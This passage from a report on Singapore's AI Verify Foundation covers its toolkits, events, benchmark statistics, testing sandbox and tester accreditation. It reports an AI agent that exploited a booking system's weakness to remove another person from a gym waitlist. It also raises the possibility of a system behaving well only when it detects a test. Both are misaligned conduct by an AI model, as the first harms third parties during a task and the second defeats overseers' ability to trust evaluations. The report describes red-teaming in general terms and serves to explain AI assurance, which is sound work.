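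Training also gives people little reason to contribute. Someone who improves the core of AI Verify gives free labour to a government subsidiary, and an employer has little reason to pay for that unless its customers ask for AI Verify reports. This lack of incentive may well be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the code.

No later published count seems to use Lim and Chng's method, so it is uncertain whether the number of contributors has grown since 2024. Development has continued. DepScope, a website that compiles data on software packages, dates version 2.2.1 of the test engine to 20 March 2026. It also lists 128 downloads a week, which is low for a library that all the official tests rely on, though the figure may exclude companies that install the whole toolkit as a ready-made bundle. Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' work, reports that one developer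 with "imda" in the username worked on the toolkit for nine months between October 2024 and August 2025. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that IMDA's own staff were still doing much of the building.

In 2024 the American company H2O.ai agreed to contribute code and benchmarks to the Foundation's other toolkit, Project Moonshot, as the company announced in *H2O.ai Collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*.

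The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS) provided the clearest example of another organisation extending AI Verify itself when it launched the AI Markets Toolkit on 24 September 2025. *Singapore competition regulator launches AI self-assessment toolkit* (Tun-atiruj, 2025) describes it as a free combination of checklists and technical tests. Companies use it, on its own or as a plugin within AI Verify, to assess whether their AI models and practices comply with competition and consumer protection law. The plugin design evidently works for subjects well beyond the original 11 principles. But CCS is a government body and, according to its *Fact Sheet*, developed the toolkit with IMDA, so the toolkit is not the work of the independent open-source community that the Foundation set out to build.

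## The 2024 anniversary and October meet-up, and what followed

By its first anniversary, the Foundation had Project Moonshot, a toolkit that, unlike the one taught in the 2023 workshops, could test chatbots. From then on, the Foundation's events were mostly about applications built on LLMs, and increasingly about the outside firms that test them.

### The anniversary at Capella

The Foundation held its anniversary party at the Capella Singapore hotel during ATxSG 2024. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) reports that more than 200 people came but does not give the exact date. The ATxAI conference, held at the same hotel on 31 May 2024, included a demonstration of Moonshot (AI Verify Foundation, *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024*, 2024). IMDA (2024) dated its press release on the Moonshot launch the same day. The party was probably on 31 May or shortly before, because guests saw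 only a "teaser" of Moonshot.

Lew Chuen Hong, then IMDA's chief executive, said that membership had doubled from 60 to over 120. Two new premier members, AWS and Dell, also spoke. AWS promised to contribute testing algorithms, while Dell pledged more generally to work with other members.

At the party, Ong Chen Hui, the Foundation's chair, announced two measures for companies that answer to more than one set of rules. The first was a mapping between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The second was a plan to merge AI Verify with Veritas, the toolkit of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks and insurers. The Foundation dates the integration to April 2025 and says it lets financial institutions meet a common safety baseline and MAS's testing requirements together.

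### The October meet-up

On 10 October 2024, over 130 people came to a meet-up at PIXEL, the venue of the first one in August 2023. Shameek Kundu, the new executive director, presented the Foundation's plans. The team also demonstrated Moonshot live and ran a help desk for it.

Members gave short talks, which AI Verify Foundation's *Oct 2024 Meet-Up* (2024) had advertised as five to ten minutes each. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) lists five speakers from four companies:

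- Jordan Seow of H2O.ai applied lessons from model risk management, the practice by which banks check the models they rely on, to generative AI.
- Han Yang Quek and Marcus Tan of the cybersecurity company Ensign InfoSecurity discussed adversarial AI, meaning attempts to make a model fail on purpose, and how to reduce the weaknesses that such attempts expose.
- Li Ming Tsai of Red Hat presented an open-source approach to security and safety.
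- April Chin of Resaro spoke about AI assurance as a way to turn principles into practice.

All four companies supply AI, security or testing. In the Foundation's descriptions of the talks, no company explained what happened when it tested its own chatbot. This matters because the Foundation was asking companies with their own chatbots to adopt Moonshot.

### How a benchmark works

According to the AI Verify Foundation, Moonshot is for developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems, who can use it before or after they deploy an application. It offers benchmarking, which scores answers to a fixed set of prompts, and red-teaming, in which a tester tries to make the system misbehave.

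The Foundation compares a benchmark to an exam. One of its sample questions is a true-or-false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The answer is "false", because nasi lemak is Malay. A question like this tests an application on local facts that a developer elsewhere might never think to check.

To build a benchmark, a tester chooses a risk, collects prompts relevant to it and decides what counts as a good answer. The software sends each prompt to the application and applies a scoring rule to the reply. A program can check the reply to a true-or-false question against an answer key. Free-text replies are harder to score because a person or another model has to judge them, and either can be wrong. Moonshot's core benchmarks cover five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.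 Testers can also add their own benchmarks and metrics for a particular use, according to Resaro, which helped test early versions.

Suppose an insurer uses 200 prompts to test its chatbot, which answers customers' questions about travel policies. All figures here are invented.

| Risk | Prompts | Passed | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers about policies | 120 | 114 | 95% | 90–98% |
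| Leaking customers' data | 50 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Giving in to adversarial prompts | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| Total | 200 | 188 | 94% | |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true pass rates consistent with the result, assuming the prompts are a random sample of relevant prompts. Moonshot's method includes such intervals, which are useful here because 30 prompts give a very imprecise estimate. The chatbot might resist nine in ten adversarial prompts, or fewer than two in three.

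The total of 94 per cent is the least informative number in the table because it depends on how many prompts of each kind the insurer happened to include. With equal numbers of each, the same pass rates would give about 92 per cent. The total also doesn't show the one result that should worry the insurer, that a fifth of the adversarial prompts worked.

The error rate in the first row may be accurate for the benchmark but too low for customers' questions, because customers may ask kinds of questions that the benchmark left out. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a month. At a 5 per cent error rate, the chatbot would give 500 wrong answers. But if 1,000 of those questions mix Malay with English, the benchmark had none like them, and the chatbot gets 30 per cent of them wrong, it would make 300 errors on these and 450 on the other 9,000. The total would be 750, which is 50 per cent more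 than forecast.

The perfect score for data leakage calls for even more caution. If the chatbot leaked data once in every 200 attempts, a test with 50 prompts would still find no leaks about 78 per cent of the time. Someone who sent 1,000 such prompts could expect five leaks.

The scores also do not separate trivial errors from serious ones. One of the six wrong answers about policies might give the wrong opening hours, and another might tell a customer that the policy covers surgery abroad when it does not. The Foundation therefore recommends that testers also read the failed cases, and the insurer would probably learn most from these.

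In red-teaming, the tester chooses something the application should not do, writes a prompt that might cause it, reads the reply and adjusts the next prompt, rather than working through a fixed list of questions. Software can produce variations faster than a person can. The tester records which attempts worked so that the developer can fix the weaknesses and try the same prompts again. A red team can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but its success rate is hard to compare between applications because it depends on the testers' skill and patience.

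### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Some safety claims cover everything a system might do. For example, an insurer might want to claim that its chatbot will never reveal a customer's records. Testing could disprove this by finding one leak, but it could never prove it, because there are always prompts that nobody has tried. Better benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. A system that could tell a test from real use might also behave well only during the test, which would make its score misleading no matter how many prompts the tester used.

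AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add another difficulty. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes an agent whose user had asked it to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A benchmark that measured only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

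The Foundation and IMDA have responded to this last point. Their starter kit for testing agents, which IMDA announced on 14 October 2026, covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reads, whether it stays within its permissions and whether the safeguards work. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. A tester could have caught the gym booking by reading the logs. But logs record only what the agent did in situations that somebody tested or monitored, so the general objection still applies.

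Testing is still useful. To decide whether to launch the chatbot and what to fix first, the insurer needs a rough error rate and a list of failures more than a proof. For the stronger claim about customer records, it would do better to rely on design, because a chatbot with no access to the records can't leak them, whatever anyone types.

### From demonstrations to real applications

In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) reports that the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI, from ten industries including finance and healthcare. The AI Verify Foundation says testing ran between March and May and involved more than 100 people from over 30 organisations. In the 2022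 pilot of AI Verify, by contrast, companies tested themselves.

The main finding was that the risks of generative AI often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. Participants struggled to narrow a long list of possible risks to the tests that suited one application, and IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout. The Straits Times reported that the Foundation and IMDA also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Kundu told the newspaper that the technology was not yet good enough to trust blindly.

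These conclusions support hiring experts, which suited the 16 testing firms, but they are still plausible. The insurer's benchmark went wrong because nobody who knew its customers had pointed out that many of them mix languages. The finding also means that Moonshot is limited on its own, since a ready-made benchmark covers only what applications have in common.

IMDA turned the lessons into a draft starter kit for testing LLM applications and asked for comments until 25 June 2025. The draft covered four risks, and the Foundation's current list has a fifth, bias in decision-making. IMDA released the kit in January 2026, and it remains voluntary.

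The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, announced in July 2025, made the pairing of testers and companies a continuing programme. The Foundation and IMDA charge nothing for introductions or guidance. A testing firm may charge its client, and the two bodies have been working on a subsidy for part of that fee. Singapore's regulators can observe a test unless the participant refuses. Regulators who take part are not expected to give any assurance about how they will treat the application later. These terms make it easy for a nervous company to join, but they also mean a regulator might never hear about a bad result.

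By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). GovInsider counts the 30 from February 2025, when the pilot began. The pilot had 17 deployers and the sandbox's latest group had 13, so the total very likely includes both, and the sandbox itself added about 13 applications in its first ten months.

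There were only thirteen applications, but some could do real damage if they failed. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that junior doctors use to look up guidance on diagnosis and drug doses. AIDX tested one that gives children and young people early emotional support. Vulcan tested an internal chatbot at the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikorn. The tests covered Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, which is close to the problem the invented insurer missed.

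### What the event accounts leave out

The Foundation named its 2026 event series the AI Assurance Exchange. It held the first event on 21 April as part of a week of meetings of the international committee that writes AI standards. More than 250 people attended, and speakers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the US standards agency NIST, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Singapore has proposed a standard to that committee on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI. The proposed standard builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If the committee adopts it, methods that the Foundation helped to develop could reach companies unfamiliar with its work.

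In May, over 80 practitioners discussed the 13 sandbox cases, and more than 200 guests came to a reception at Capella. Lee Wan Sie, who had spoken for IMDA at the first meet-up in 2023, had by then replaced Kundu as executive director.

Nearly all of this information comes from the host. The Foundation's accounts record how many people came, who spoke and what they praised. At the anniversary, Lee Hickin of Microsoft said that on transparency AI Verify was "already winning the game", but Microsoft is a premier member of the Foundation. The accounts do not record how many guests went on to run Moonshot, what they found or whether they changed anything. News reports are also of limited help. Chee and AsiaOne both covered the October 2026 event mainly through the speech of IMDA's new chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, and neither quoted a critic.

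The events may have had effects that press releases don't record, such as guests meeting one another or a data scientist learning to use Moonshot at the help desk. The attendance of 130 guests shows only that people were interested. The sandbox case studies are better evidence, since each describes an actual test of a named application. But they cover only companies that volunteered, which probably leaves out those with the most to hide.

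### Accrediting the testers

Companies that wanted an outside test had no easy way to choose a tester because, the Foundation said in EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm. On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, by then Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme to fill this gap. On 14 October, at an AI Assurance Exchange on agents, Ng named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

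The Foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as the starter kit, and reviews the firm's track record, finances, capacity and business activity in Singapore. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, firms pay no fee for accreditation and must renew it after 12 months. Accreditation covers particular kinds of testing, so being good at testing chatbots does not qualify a firm to test every AI system.

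The Foundation says accreditation is "not a guarantee" that a tested system is safe. A test covers an agreed list of risks at one point in time, so a good report from an accredited firm would not cover later updates to the invented insurer's chatbot. Tests also leave out differences in how a company deploys the system and problems that arise when it connects to other software. The company that hires the tester remains responsible for the risks it accepts.

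The published criteria cover competence at some length but do not include independence from clients. This omission is more serious, because a tester has some reason to be lenient with a client that is paying it. At the May event, Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, another testing firm, said that accreditation would let firms prove both their competence and their independence.

The five firms in the first batch were also already familiar to the Foundation. It had named them all in May as interested in the programme, and all but PwC had tested applications in the latest sandbox group. This overlap is unsurprising in a young field, where firms with a track record are likely to have earned some of it in the sandbox. But the programme has so far mostly confirmed the Foundation's existing partners, and a firm new to the Foundation would be a better test of it.

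### Resaro's two roles

Resaro is now both an accredited tester and a premier member. It describes itself as a "founding and premier member", although it was not among the seven at the launch. It has also contributed test algorithms to AI Verify and worked on Moonshot as a design partner. In a statement published by TechNode Global, April Chin called the company both a premier member and "an independent AI assurance provider". Resaro is not independent of the body that accredits it, though it may well be independent of the companies whose systems it tests.

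None of this shows that Resaro received favourable treatment. The other four firms are not premier members, so a firm does not need a vote to be accredited. The AI Verify Foundation's charter does not list accreditation among the Governing Committee's tasks, and Resaro's work on the tools is a good reason to think it competent.

Outsiders can't rule out favouritism, because the published criteria contain no rule on conflicts of interest. One may exist in the programme's full terms or in the agreements that members sign, but a company choosing between Resaro and a rival can't rely on a rule it hasn't seen. As a premier member, Resaro also has a say in the tools its competitors may use, even if it has none in their accreditation. The Foundation could easily resolve most of these concerns by publishing who assesses applicants and requiring anyone with a stake in the result to take no part in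 the decision. This would be easiest before October 2027, when the first five accreditations come up for renewal.
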